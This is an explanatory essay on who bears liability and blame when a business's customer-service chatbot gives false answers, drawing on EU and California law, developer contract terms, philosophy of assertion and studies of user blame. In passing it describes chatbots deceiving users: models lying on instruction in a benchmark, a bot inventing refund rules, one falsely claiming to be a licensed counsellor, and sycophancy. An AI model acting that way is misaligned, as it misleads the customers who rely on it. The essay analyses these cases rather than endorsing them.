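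A bot that only answers questions about returns is not high-risk. The Act requires the bot's provider to make clear to customers that they are dealing with AI, but sets no standard for how often the bot's answers must be true. The roles still affect compensation, because the Directive treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer.

Some of the AI Act's rules began to apply on 2 August 2026, but a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus postponed others, according to Mittelstand Cafe's *KI-Verordnung* (2026). The European Commission proposed the package in 2025, partly to give companies more time to prepare for the high-risk rules.

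### California rules out one defence

California's AB 316 bars one defence, that the AI caused the harm autonomously. According to DLA Piper, the law applies when someone claims that an AI system harmed them and the defendant "developed, modified, or used" it. That wording could cover the developer, the contractor and the shop alike. The law doesn't decide whether a chatbot is a product or which company should pay.

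The claimant still has to prove her case. Defendants can present evidence about what caused the harm, whether they could have foreseen it and how far others were at fault. Under California law, the clinic in Hamm could not have avoided liability by arguing that its chatbot acted on its own, but it could have tried to show that it could not have foreseen the answer.

If Tarn's customer sued there, the shop could point out that the contractor had ignored a broken search, and the contractor could reply that the shop had moved the page without telling anyone. The developer could argue that the model would have answered correctly with the right document. All three arguments are about what people and companies did, and the agency's counterfactual tests would be useful evidence for each.

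### Can the shop recover what it pays?

Tarn's best chance of recovering money is a claim against its old contractor. English law normally requires a business that supplies a service to use reasonable care and skill. The contractor had seen the bot making up rules and told no one, which is strong evidence that it fell short of that standard. But Tarn moved the returns page and approved the system prompt, so a court might not let it recover everything. The contract may also limit the amount, and a small agency may be unable to pay.

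Recovering money from the developer is harder. If the contractor rented the model in its own name, Tarn has no contract with the developer. Even the contractor could probably recover little. OpenAI's standard business terms in 2025 made customers solely responsible for evaluating whether the output was accurate and suitable for their purpose. Anthropic's terms required customers to warn their own users not to rely on factual statements without checking them.

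Both companies agreed to indemnify business customers against intellectual property claims, which means covering the cost if, for example, someone claimed that the model's output infringed their copyright. The indemnity did not cover losses from false answers. OpenAI's terms also required customers to indemnify the company against claims arising from the applications they had built. A lawsuit over Tarn's bot could therefore cost the contractor money even if the customer had sued OpenAI.

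Both sets of terms generally capped the developer's liability at what its own customer had paid it over the previous twelve months. Suppose the bot misled 1,000 of Tarn's customers, who each lost £150, and the contractor had paid the developer £2,000 that year. Tarn would owe £150,000, and the developer would contribute at most £2,000, even if the contractor could prove a breach. If English law governed the contract, the contractor would have to go to court to find out whether the cap was an unreasonable limit in standard terms, which the court could refuse to enforce.

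A duty to check the output makes sense for an employee who uses a model to draft a letter and can read it before sending. Nobody at Tarn reads the bot's reply before the customer does, so the shop can only test the bot in advance or filter its answers automatically. A developer that sells its model for live customer service knows this, which makes it harder to justify leaving the whole cost of an unchecked answer with the customer.

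The developer can reasonably object to covering every loss, at least at the prices it charges. It earns a fraction of a penny for an answer and cannot know whether the question concerns a £10 torch or a surgeon's qualifications. If it were liable for every loss, it would have to charge all its customers for the risks that a few of them take. A deployer with more bargaining power could pay for better terms, such as a higher liability cap for errors that persist after the deployer has reported them.

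In the EU, companies cannot use a contract to limit what they owe an injured person under the new Directive, but they have some freedom to agree who bears the cost afterwards. The Directive allows a manufacturer to agree not to seek reimbursement from a small software maker whose software it uses. If Tarn had signed such an agreement with its agency, the shop would have to pay the agency's share of the poisoned camper's claim.

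Before signing a contract, a deployer can at least make sure it will be able to prove what went wrong. Reed Smith advises companies to check that their suppliers are obliged to provide the information needed to defend a claim. For Tarn, that would mean a contract that entitles it to the full record behind each conversation and requires the agency to report faults and changes of model. Without the July records, the shop might know that its old contractor had been careless but be unable to prove that the carelessness had misled the customer.

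## Who, if anyone, makes the assertion when a chatbot speaks?

Contracts and statutes can determine who is liable for a chatbot's false answer without determining who asserted it. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone did, and if so, whether it was the system or the organisation behind it. Who made the assertion affects whom a misled customer can accuse of lying and who can retract it.

Suppose Tarn's bot tells a customer, "We refund within 90 days." The limit is actually 60, so when he returns a stove after 75 days, the shop refuses the refund. Suppose also that a general assistant such as ChatGPT tells a home baker that US law requires food labels to name eight allergens, when it now requires nine. Both are false answers, but that term depends on how a reasonable reader understands the words, so it doesn't settle whether there was a speaker.

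### What an assertion requires

To assert something is to present it as true and become answerable for it, which takes more than saying the words. Green and Michel (2022), in *What Might Machines Mean?*, give the example of an actor who says on stage that he knew Yorick, but is not claiming to have known anyone of that name. Similarly, someone who says that N'Djamena is the capital of Chad only to test a microphone has not asserted it.

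Someone who asserts something is answerable for it in several ways. Green and Michel point out that the speaker can be accused of error if the claim is false, and of something more serious if they lied or had no good reason for it. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, add that listeners expect a speaker to defend the claim against reasonable challenges, give reasons for it, avoid contradicting it a moment later, and withdraw it if it proves unsupported.

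Philosophers disagree about what must go on in a speaker's mind for the speaker to assert something. On Paul Grice's influential account, the speaker intends the listener to form a belief, partly by recognising that intention. Other accounts depend mainly on whether the speaker takes part in a practice with rules about truthfulness. Grice's requirement is harder for a chatbot to meet, though the other may be just as hard if nobody can hold the chatbot to the rules.

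### Indifference to the truth

One argument that chatbots don't make assertions starts from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's description of bullshit as speech without concern for whether it is true. A liar, by contrast, has to pay attention to the truth to hide it.

Some philosophers think chatbots are indifferent to truth, whether or not they have intentions. A system without intentions cannot intend to tell the truth, and if it has something like intentions, they come from a design meant to produce text that resembles what a person would write. In both cases, its correct answers come from the same process as its false ones. They also dislike the word "hallucination", because it suggests that the system tried to perceive something and failed.

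A politician who doesn't care whether a figure is right still asserts it, and voters can hold her to it. So even if a chatbot is indifferent to the truth, we can conclude that it asserts nothing only by adding the premise that it cannot be answerable for what it produces.

Indifference to truth also fits a base model better than a finished chatbot. In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) accept that a model may acquire the function of describing the world if its developer fine-tunes it to be correct or to stay close to its sources. Even plain grading, which rewards only correct answers, gives the system some connection with the truth.

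There is some evidence of that connection inside the models. Williams and Bayne cite experiments on two Llama models in which researchers found patterns of internal activity that tracked whether a statement was true. Altering those patterns made the models treat false statements as true and true statements as false. This is hard to reconcile with complete indifference to truth, though it doesn't show that a model uses such a pattern every time it answers.

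Mallory (2023) reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*. Mallory holds that a chatbot's output is literally meaningless but has meaning within a game of make-believe. Users treat the chatbot as a character who can talk, much as children might treat a cardboard box as a fire engine. Williams and Bayne object that this theory puts chatbots in the same category as calculators, even though chatbots come much closer to human use of language.

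Tarn's customer is a further difficulty for the theory. He was not knowingly pretending that someone had told him the refund period, and the shop had set up the chat window so that customers would rely on its answers.

### Can a chatbot be answerable?

Williams and Bayne take seriously the case that the chatbot itself makes assertions. People use chatbots because the answers are informative often enough, and a chatbot can also ask a question, give a warning or tell a story. Users object to a falsehood in an answer but not in a short story, which suggests that they treat some of the output as claims.

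The system may still lack a full understanding of its words, beliefs and intentions, and a sense of what its listener thinks. Williams and Bayne reply that these abilities come in degrees. A blind person can partly understand "red" through its relations to other concepts. A toddler who answers "Zoo!" when asked what she did today comes close to asserting that she went to the zoo, even if she has little idea what her listener already knows. Williams and Bayne call this proto-assertion and think chatbots do it too, though with a different mix of abilities from a toddler's.

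The philosopher Bernard Williams set a stricter test by tying assertion to a speaker's decision to say something that may or may not match what they believe. The models that lied on instruction in KnownLieBench came close to passing, because their false answers contradicted what they had already stated and did not result from a malfunction. But the experiment cannot show whether the models decided anything in Williams's sense.

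Butlin and Viebahn give a different reason for thinking that current chatbots fail to make assertions, which is that nobody can sanction them. As Williams and Bayne explain the argument, a speaker must be sensitive to others tracking its credibility and must have something to lose when that credibility falls. Users can track how reliable a chatbot is, and human ratings shape its behaviour during training, but there is little reason to think that losing credibility is bad for the chatbot itself.

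Butlin and Viebahn compare a chatbot to a thermometer with a button for reporting wrong readings. After enough reports, the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself. It responds to criticism, but it makes no assertions and nobody has punished it. Retraining a model after complaints looks much the same.

For Williams and Bayne, meeting only some of these conditions is another sign that a chatbot is making proto-assertions. That may correctly describe its abilities, but it is little use to the customer with the stove, who needs someone to honour the statement or withdraw it. If he stops trusting the bot, Tarn may lose his custom, and the developer may lose Tarn's if Tarn then rents a different model.

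### The organisation as the speaker

In *Artificial Speech and Its Authors*, Nickel (2013) attributes the content of a machine's speech to the machine and its force to the person or company that deploys it. The force makes the words an assertion, a promise or a question.

Nickel's example of machine-made content is a set of driving directions from Amsterdam to Irkutsk, which perhaps no human had considered before Google's software produced it. To explain the force of such content, he describes a father, Bart, who sends his eight-year-old daughter, Lisa, to buy a bag of flour. Lisa handles the details and does the talking, but anyone who wants to know why they bought that flour should ask Bart.

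The same division explains how a company can lie through a machine. Nickel imagines a coffee retailer that pays the engineers of a navigation system to misstate the fastest route, so that drivers pass its shops. The system works as intended, and the engineers, not the system, deceive the drivers. If Tarn instructed its bot to deny refunds the shop knew it owed, Tarn would be lying whether or not the model had any beliefs.

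Nickel also described a case like *Moffatt* eleven years earlier, in which an airline ticket system did not include a recent price rise and the company refused to honour the sales because they did not reflect its intentions. He expected law and convention to settle part of the question of whom a machine speaks for, and accepted that it might sometimes speak for nobody.

Green and Michel are more definite, arguing that a machine can perform speech acts for a principal, the person or body it represents, if its words stay within the principal's commitments. Their example is RobotCop, an imagined police robot that questions speeding drivers and then decides whether to warn or fine them. They argue that because RobotCop represents facts and pursues objectives, it can assert and warn on the police department's behalf without the complicated intentions that Grice required. They doubt that a system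 that only sends out automatic speeding fines asserts anything.

Green and Michel's condition fits true answers better than invented ones. Tarn has committed itself to 60 days, so a bot that offers 90 has gone beyond that commitment. A falsehood would be easier to attribute to the shop if the shop had ordered it, and Green and Michel imagine robots that the police have designed to lie. They present their condition as sufficient but not necessary, so it leaves open whether Tarn is the speaker.

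A better condition would depend on which subjects the organisation has assigned to the chatbot. A new shop assistant who misstates the refund period still speaks for the shop, because answering such questions is her job. This condition also explains why the chatbot's offer of 100,000 yuan in the Hangzhou case was not the company's promise, since nobody had given it the job of offering compensation.

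Butlin and Viebahn raise a general objection to treating chatbots as proxies, which Williams and Bayne endorse. Someone who reads out another person's script only passes on that person's words. A spokesperson who chooses her own words makes her own assertions about what the principal believes, so she needs the same mental abilities as any other speaker. A chatbot has no script to read and may lack those abilities. The objection mainly affects views that count the chatbot as a speaker too. Tarn could be the only speaker if it endorsed the bot's answers in advance by putting the bot in charge of questions about returns.

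*Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* raises a different objection to the proxy view, arguing that the commitments people take on in conversation always attach to the particular speaker. A customer who asks "Why did you tell me 90 days?" wants a reply from whoever told him, and no manager at Tarn took part in the chat. But he would have the same problem if a human assistant had misinformed him and then left the company. The manager could still withdraw the statement and apologise on the shop's behalf.

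### Can a company assert anything?

Tarn can be the speaker only if a company is the kind of thing that can speak. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List builds on earlier work with the philosopher Philip Pettit to argue that some organised groups are agents in their own right, with goals, something like beliefs, and the ability to act on both.

The argument that firms and states are literally agents is that economists and political scientists cannot explain what they do without treating them as agents. If we need a property to explain something, we have a provisional reason to think the property is real. The pedestrians on a street at a given moment do not form an agent, because treating them as one would explain nothing.

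*Five elements of group agency* (2023) adds that such a group needs an authorised spokesperson or a constructed voice, which lets it make and honour commitments. A group can assert something that none of its members believes, as a company can in a press release. Tarn could therefore have asserted that the limit was 90 days even though nobody there thought so.

Tarn also meets Butlin and Viebahn's conditions more easily than its bot does. Customers track the shop's reliability in reviews, the shop has reason to read them, and it loses sales when customers stop trusting it.

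If a firm counts as an agent because treating it as one explains its behaviour, as List argues, some AI systems may qualify for the same reason. List tentatively accepts that under certain conditions they could bear responsibility. However, Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) report in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* that wherever the law has addressed the status of AI systems, it classes them as objects, whose effects normally trace back to a person or company.

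### The weights or the conversation

Anyone who thinks that "the model" gave the customer the 90-day figure has to explain what "the model" refers to. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) compare the main candidates in *Where is the Mind?*.

The most obvious candidate for the speaker is the model's weights, the numbers fixed by training. The same weights may also be used in another shop's chatbot, which tells customers they have 14 days to return goods. The weights contain no single refund policy and do not change during a conversation, so it is hard to see how they could take a statement back. The philosopher David Chalmers rejects the weights partly because one model behaves so differently in different contexts. The computer running the model is no better a candidate, because a conversation can move between data centres and each machine handles many conversations at once.

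In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers prefers to identify the speaker as a virtual entity tied to the memory of a particular conversation. He calls it a quasi-agent with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. The prefix lets him describe how the system behaves without deciding whether it has a mind. This speaker could remember that the customer had bought a stove and correct itself two messages later.

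Another philosopher, Jonathan Birch, considers the lasting speaker an illusion. A model produces its reply in small steps, and Birch thinks little connects one step to the next beyond the transcript and the unchanged weights. Beckmann and Butlin reply that much more carries over, because the model stores the results of processing each earlier piece of text and later steps draw on them. In Llama 3 70B, a step that follows 100 pieces of text can draw on 64,000 sets of stored results (8 in each of 80 layers for each piece).

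Some of this stored information resembles a plan. When researchers asked Claude to write a line that rhymed with "grab it", the concept "rabbit" became active before the model began the line, and influenced the words leading up to the rhyme.

If the service switches to a different model during the chat, the new model cannot use the stored results and must process the transcript again. Beckmann and Butlin conclude that the speaker has changed, while Chalmers thinks the same speaker can continue as long as the new model takes over the conversation. On either view, the customer who opens a new chat to complain is talking to a different speaker, and the one that told him 90 days is no longer there to defend or withdraw the claim.

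### How the system prompt helps to make the speaker

The speaker might instead be a character that the model plays. Beckmann and Butlin trace this idea to earlier work, including a 2023 paper by Murray Shanahan and colleagues, that presented language models as able to take on many roles. In *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024), the model refines its role as the conversation goes on.

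On this view, the system prompt both instructs the speaker and helps create it. Suppose Tarn's prompt tells the model that it is Tess, a member of the shop's support team, and that customers have 90 days to claim a refund. The prompt sets up Tess and gives her the false belief. The contractor who wrote it and the shop that approved it therefore share authorship of both Tess and what she says. Much of the rest of Tess comes from the developer, because post-training makes a helpful assistant the model's usual character.

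Research on the internal workings of models gives this view some support. Beckmann and Butlin describe studies that found patterns of activity corresponding to traits, including sycophancy and a tendency to hallucinate. Strengthening or weakening these patterns can change how a model behaves across many subjects. In another study, researchers had three models play 275 roles, from analyst to ghost. In one model, four dimensions accounted for 70% of the variation between the roles, while in another, it took 19 to account for the same share. In all three, the most important dimension separated the usual assistant from more fantastical characters.

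A recent result suggests that even a model's internal representation of a claim as true or false depends on the character it is playing. If so, the question of what the model believes about refunds may have no answer until someone specifies the character.

Tess may not be much of a character, however. Beckmann and Butlin reserve the word "persona" for a stable set of beliefs, values and traits that is recognisable across conversations. Giving the trained assistant a name and a job title may leave it almost unchanged. Whether any character has a mind is also controversial. Keeling and Street (2026) defend the idea against Birch in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*.

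The character view also changes how to describe the new agency's tests. If the prompt is part of what makes the speaker, then by replacing the prompt the agency was comparing two speakers, not giving the same bot better instructions. This doesn't change how many false answers each prompt produced, but "the bot would have told the truth with a better prompt" becomes a claim about a somewhat different bot.

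### Who said "We refund within 90 days"?

| Possible speaker | "We refund within 90 days" | "US law requires labels to name eight allergens" |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | The customer took generated text for a claim | The baker did the same |
| The conversation | A speaker that lasted only as long as the chat | A speaker that lasted only as long as the chat |
| The character | Tess, whom the prompt presented as one of the staff | The usual assistant, mainly the developer's creation |
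| The organisation | Tarn | The company that offers the assistant, if it stands behind the answers |

The main reason to treat Tarn as the speaker is that it put the bot on its website to tell customers what the shop will do. Tarn is also the only candidate that can make the sentence true, by refunding everyone who returns goods within 90 days. The word "we" is a further clue. Weights and conversations do not give refunds, and although Tess might as a member of staff, her "we" would still mean the shop. The pronoun is only a clue because "Tarn refunds within 90 days" would have committed the shop just as much.

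It is harder to say who asserts the answer about allergens. The company behind the assistant has no policy on food labels, cannot make the sentence true, and warns users that answers may be wrong. Williams and Bayne think that general-purpose chatbots usually have no clear principal. The warning doesn't settle whether the company is making a claim, since a person who says "I may be wrong, but I think it's eight" has still made a cautious one. Courts may attribute such answers to the company anyway. Vetrugno, in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, describes the Munich court as treating Google's overviews as authorship rather than retrieval. But a court can have good reasons to hold a company responsible for text it never meant to assert.

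If nobody stands behind the answer, the baker has less reason to believe it. *The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow et al., 2025) argues that if machines cannot be held responsible, their outputs can serve as reasons for belief only in limited circumstances. She could still rely on the assistant because it has usually been right, as she relies on an oven thermometer. Its reliability would then matter more than who was speaking. If the company had advertised the assistant as a dependable source on food safety, the company itself would have asserted that, and she could hold the company to it.

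## Can responsibility disappear when it is spread over many parties?

If no company vouches for a general assistant's answer about food labels, perhaps nobody is to blame when the answer is false. A responsibility gap is a harm for which it seems unfair to blame any person or organisation. Such a gap might arise because nobody could predict what a machine would do, or because so many people contributed that no one's part seems large enough to justify blame.

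### Machines that nobody fully controls

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that machines that learn create gaps in responsibility. The argument starts from the familiar idea that blame requires knowledge and control. With ordinary machines, these conditions divide responsibility simply between operator and manufacturer. The operating manual specifies what the machine will do, so the operator is in control. Someone who burns down their house with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

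Learning machines upset that division. Matthias imagines a lift system that adapts to a building's traffic by trial and error and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses a meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will approach the best possible, but it cannot predict what the lifts will do on a given morning. Inspecting a neural network does not help, because it contains no list of what it has learned.

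People cannot always supervise such machines either. Matthias discusses a program that diagnoses lung cancer where no senior pathologist is available. If an expert could check every diagnosis, nobody would need the program. He concludes that it would be unjust to blame manufacturers or operators for behaviour they cannot control. He thinks society will not give these machines up, so it has to find a way to deal with the gap in responsibility.

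Much of this applies to chatbots. The developer cannot tell from the weights what the model will say to Tarn's customers, and Tarn uses the bot so that its staff do not have to write or check each reply. Unlike Matthias's lift, which changes its own rules while in use, a chatbot keeps the same weights while it talks to customers. The contractor can therefore test the same network that customers will use, although a new document or prompt can still change the answers.

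The argument also covers only some false answers. If the bot copies an outdated page or follows an instruction to refuse refunds, the answer can be traced to the person who wrote the page or the instruction. A gap in responsibility is more plausible when the model invents a rule or misreads a correct one.

### Many hands and three other barriers

A responsibility gap can also arise when machines are easy to predict. In 1980 the political scientist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to an organisation's decision that nobody seems answerable for the result. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) point out that bureaucracies and companies can create gaps in blame without any learning machines. AI adds more contributors and makes their work harder to trace.

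Tarn's July answer is a poor example of a responsibility gap, because the old contractor saw the bot making up rules and told no one. Suppose instead that the contractor had noticed nothing. A web designer moved the returns page without knowing that the bot used it. A programmer left the search on its default setting, which gives no warning when it finds nothing. The developer released a model that tends to make up an answer when a search finds nothing. Each could say that their own step was ordinary and that someone else's made it harmful.

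Even then, somebody should have arranged for the shop to tell the contractor when pages moved. If Tarn gave nobody that job, its managers may be to blame for how they organised the work. Shares of causation can be made to add up to a fixed total, but blame has no such total, so each person's blame need not shrink as more people are involved. If three employees know that the search is broken and each leaves it to the others, each may deserve as much blame as one employee who knew and did nothing.

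In 1996 Helen Nissenbaum listed "many hands" as one of four barriers to accountability in a society that relies on computers. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, applies the same four barriers to machine learning. All four could arise in what Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh (2023) call an algorithmic supply chain, such as the one behind Tarn's bot.

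| Barrier | How it could arise at Tarn | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Many hands | The shop, the contractor and the developer each point to another's step | Nobody had the job of checking the whole system |
| "Bugs" | The contractor calls the invented rule an unavoidable fault of language models | The choice of model, prompt and filter affects how often it happens |
| The computer as scapegoat | The shop tells the customer that the AI got it wrong | People decided to let the AI answer questions about refunds |
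| Ownership without liability | The developer keeps control of the model while its terms leave customers to check the output | The company best able to change the model may pay very little when it fails |

Nissenbaum compared blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting. The bullet is a cause but has no intentions. The excuse that bugs are inevitable is harder to dismiss than it was in 1996, because some errors follow from the statistical methods behind language models. Cooper and colleagues reply that people's view of which errors are unavoidable changes as tools improve. Many researchers, for example, set out to reduce unfair discrimination by algorithms instead of treating it as unavoidable. Similarly, once a shop can easily check its bot's answers against its returns policy, failing to do so begins to look careless.

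### What a known error rate changes

People at Tarn could have predicted that the bot would mislead someone, even if they couldn't have predicted that it would mislead this particular customer about her tent. An error rate of just 1% on a common question would mislead about 100 of every 10,000 customers who asked it. Similarly, we blame a caterer who serves undercooked chicken to 200 guests, though the caterer doesn't know which of them will fall ill.

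Matthias rejects this reply in a footnote. He argues that even if 97% of lifts operate within 1% of their best performance, the figure does not guarantee that a machine will make no errors, so it does not help to decide who is responsible. He is right that knowing a percentage does not give anyone control over a single answer. But blame does not require a guarantee, because it can rest on the decision to expose people to a known risk, which someone did control.

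Matthias's cancer example contains a decision of this kind. The programmer made missed cancers very unlikely by accepting more false alarms, which Matthias regards as the right choice and a reason not to blame the programmer. If so, a programmer who knowingly made the opposite choice could deserve blame. Developers face a similar choice when they decide how readily a model should decline to answer, as do deployers when they decide which questions to pass to staff. In another footnote, Matthias accepts that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts without properly advertising their dangers. He treats this as a separate matter, but it covers much of what a customer misled by a chatbot would complain about.

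An error rate can also serve as an excuse. Cooper and colleagues imagine a system that detects tumours with 94% accuracy. When it gets a patient's result wrong, the engineers can say it is performing exactly as expected. If the patient rejects that explanation, the engineers can call the mistake a bug. Cooper and colleagues object that the margin of error results from human decisions and should not be treated as a fixed property of the system. If Tarn defends its bot as 99% accurate, the customer can fairly ask who accepted a 1% error rate, and why.

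The known error rate closes most of the gap for questions that a deployer can expect. The Hamm court reasoned similarly when it found that a clinic should have expected its chatbot to hallucinate about its doctors' titles. The rate closes less of the gap for questions that nobody thought to test. If the bot is always wrong about a topic that makes up one question in 500, that topic adds only 0.2 percentage points to the overall rate. The overall rate also doesn't show how serious a mistake is, since a wrong answer about returning a torch counts the same as one about using a gas stove inside a tent.

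Some harms will still be nobody's fault. Suppose Tarn tests its bot thoroughly, checks each answer against its policy and promises to honour any mistake, but the bot still misleads one customer in 100,000. Everyone may have done what they reasonably could. This can happen without AI too. Matthias describes a technician on Earth who loses a remotely controlled Mars vehicle in a sandstorm because radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive. Nobody is at fault, and society bears the cost. Tarn's customer could still get her money back even if nobody is to blame.

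Someone also has to measure the rate of false answers before anyone can act on it. The developer may know how often the model guesses, the contractor may know how often the search fails, and Tarn may know which pages have changed. The customer's risk depends on all three, and each party may assume that another is measuring it.

### One gap or several?

The philosopher Daniel Tigard denies that AI creates a responsibility gap. *Responsibility gaps and the reactive attitudes* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion by considering when emotions such as anger and resentment are fitting. It makes little sense to resent a car for breaking down. The paper argues that we should take the same "objective attitude" to AI systems, and that they therefore do not undermine our practice of holding one another responsible.

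This is a good reason not to blame the chatbot, but a weaker one for concluding that some person must be to blame instead. Each person involved may have an excuse, depending on what they knew and could have done.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think that Matthias made the problem look too new and intractable, but that those who dismiss it underestimate how AI changes responsibility. They distinguish four responsibility gaps. Matthias's is the culpability gap, in which nobody can fairly be blamed. The other three concern explanations and duties, and can exist even when someone is clearly to blame.

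In a moral accountability gap, people cannot explain their actions to one another because they relied on a system they do not understand. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of a doctor who cannot explain a diagnosis to a patient. Similarly, Tarn's manager could not tell a customer why the bot had refused her refund if the shop had kept no records.

A public accountability gap arises when citizens cannot get an explanation from a public body. AI can move decisions to technical staff, often at private companies, whose work the public cannot easily examine. New York's MyCity chatbot could have created such a gap if neither the city nor Microsoft had been able to explain why it told employers to break the law.

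An active responsibility gap arises when the people who design or use a system are not aware enough of their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it. Tarn had this problem if everyone thought someone else was measuring false answers.

These gaps seem to need different remedies. Better records would help the manager explain the refusal but would not motivate anyone to test the bot. A compensation rule might pay the customer without giving her an explanation. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci therefore doubt that more explainable AI or stricter liability would be enough alone. They favour "meaningful human control", which means designing the technology and the organisation around it so that together they respond to the relevant human reasons and abilities. At Tarn, that could mean giving one employee the records, the time and the authority to switch off the bot's answers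 about refunds. The idea is less helpful for deciding who should have appointed that employee.

### Responsibility without fault

Luciano Floridi (2016) offered another reply, "faultless responsibility", which assigns responsibility across a whole network of contributors even if none of them intended the harm. In *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023) propose a related solution for AI in health care, called shared responsibilization.

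This approach gives each party a reason to pay attention to the others' work. If Tarn, the contractor and the developer all had to answer for an invented policy, the shop would have a reason to ask what happens when the search finds nothing, and the developer to tell its customers how often the model guesses. But the approach can also treat very different conduct alike. The web designer who moved a page and the contractor who hid a known fault both contributed, but only the contractor deserves resentment. Faultless responsibility is therefore better for deciding who has a duty to pay or repair than for deciding who is to blame.

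Cooper and colleagues similarly distinguish an accountable party, who answers for what happened, from a liable one, who compensates the victim. They support strict liability for a range of harms with many contributors, because it moves the cost of bad luck from victims to those best placed to prevent the harm. But a company that pays every claim without explaining the cause may leave the fault uncorrected.

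### When the nearest person takes the blame

Spreading responsibility does not stop people from blaming someone. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci note that a culpability gap may even strengthen the desire for a scapegoat. NEBHE's *A Tech Blame Game* adds that searching for one culprit can distract from the wider problem and be unfair to whoever is singled out.

Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a situation in which the nearest operator absorbs the blame, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. Suppose Tarn's junior assistant has to review 3,000 replies in an eight-hour shift, which leaves less than ten seconds for each. If she misses a false answer, her name may be the only one in the complaint file, although her manager made careful checking impossible.

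An article on AIhub argues that Elish's idea leaves out the work such people do before anything goes wrong. They correct most of the system's mistakes, and the AI gets credit for being reliable. If Tarn's assistant corrects 99 false answers and misses the hundredth, her manager may think that the bot is reliable and that she is careless.

The blame can also fall on the customer. Cooper and colleagues describe how companies blame users for misusing a system when its interface was unclear or misleading, as in disputes over Tesla's Autopilot. Air Canada's reply that its passenger could have followed the link to the correct page had a similar effect. Users sometimes deserve part of the blame, for example if they ignore a specific correction. But a company that invites customers to rely on its bot has little right to blame them for doing so.

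### Whom users blame

In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) interviewed 34 adults about "dark patterns", which are manipulative or deceptive ways of steering people. Each participant read 11 short scenarios, each with one manipulative and one neutral chatbot reply, and discussed whether either reply seemed manipulative and, if so, who was responsible. Two of the scenarios involved clear falsehoods.

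| What the chatbot did | Blamed the company | Blamed the model | Blamed the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed to be a licensed counsellor | 22 | 8 | 2 |
| Invented academic references | 11 | 13 | 2 |

Two people blamed nobody for the counsellor's claim. Responses to the invented reference may have differed because a false licence looks like something a company designed, while an invented reference looks like a malfunction. These appearances can mislead, because a model can invent a licence without being told to, and a developer's training choices affect how often it invents references. Participants blamed users more in the flattery case, where six held them responsible for trusting the flattery. One participant thought a disclaimer put the company "in a grey area".

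In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) studied chatbot apologies in a preregistered online experiment with 162 people. Participants read conversations in which a chatbot showed gender bias, invented a reference or gave the wrong time for a booking. They then chose between pairs of apologies that were brief, explanatory or empathetic. Participants preferred explanatory apologies overall, but had no clear preference when the chatbot had invented a reference.

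The experiment did not directly ask participants whom they blamed for each error, but it did ask how far chatbots control and are responsible for their actions. The average rating was 2.53 out of 7. About 39% said that a chatbot is only a program, and about 31% pointed to the people who make or use it. In their comments on the errors, about 12% attributed the wrong booking time to the user's input or behaviour, compared with 4% for the invented reference.

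About 12% of the participants who rejected an explanatory apology complained of excuses or blame-shifting. In the bias scenario, for instance, the chatbot had attributed its assumption to stereotypes in its training data.

Kieserman, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Caught in a Mafia Romance*, analysed 2,078 Reddit posts by users of Character.AI, where people create characters for others to talk to. They found no clear agreement on whether the platform, the characters' creators or the users were responsible for unwanted replies. Their review of earlier research suggests that whom people blame depends on the setting. Customers may blame the deploying organisation for a support bot's replies, while users of the companion app Replika tended to blame its developers. These posts and studies mostly concern unpleasant or inappropriate replies, so they are only indirect evidence about false ones.

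### Why public blame is weak evidence

The interview counts come from a small group of people aged 18 to 29, with only one scenario for each type of manipulation. The participants judged imaginary cases, and Shi and colleagues caution that people may judge real ones differently. The interviewers also grouped "the company/developers" together, so we cannot tell from the 22 votes against the company whether people would blame Tarn or the firm that trained its model.

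"Responsible" also has more than one sense, and someone who answers "the model" may mean only that it caused the error. That would explain why 13 of 34 people in one study held the model responsible for invented references, while participants in the other study rated chatbots low on control and responsibility.

Larger and better-worded surveys would still be limited, because users cannot see the facts that determine who is to blame. Tarn's customer sees a logo and a false sentence, but not the system prompt, the empty search result or the contractor's decision to stay silent. If a thousand customers saw the same screen and all blamed the shop, together they would know little more than one of them could.

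Public opinion is better evidence of what people expect from a company. Those expectations matter because holding someone responsible partly means demanding certain conduct from them. If most customers expect a shop to honour its bot's answers, Tarn has a reason to do so or to say in advance that it will not. But customers' expectations cannot show whether the contractor knew about the broken search.

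## Where does each attribution put the fix?

A refund would settle the complaint about the tent, but the bot would go on giving other customers the same false answer. Tarn's new agency has to decide in September what to change. AI companies already group their fixes by layer. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card*, which covers a 2025 coding model, separates model-level measures, such as safety training, from product-level ones, such as sandboxing, which confines the model to a closed-off environment. As the deployer, Tarn has further options because it decides which questions the bot may answer.

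### Training the model to decline

If the model is to blame, the developer should train it to answer when it is likely to be right and to decline otherwise, and should grade it by a rule that penalises wrong answers, such as a confidence target. Differences between OpenAI's models suggest how much this could achieve. GPT-5-mini gave about a quarter as many wrong answers as o4-mini on SimpleQA, and GPT-6 Astra's corrected hallucination rate is less than a quarter of GPT-5.6 Sol's.

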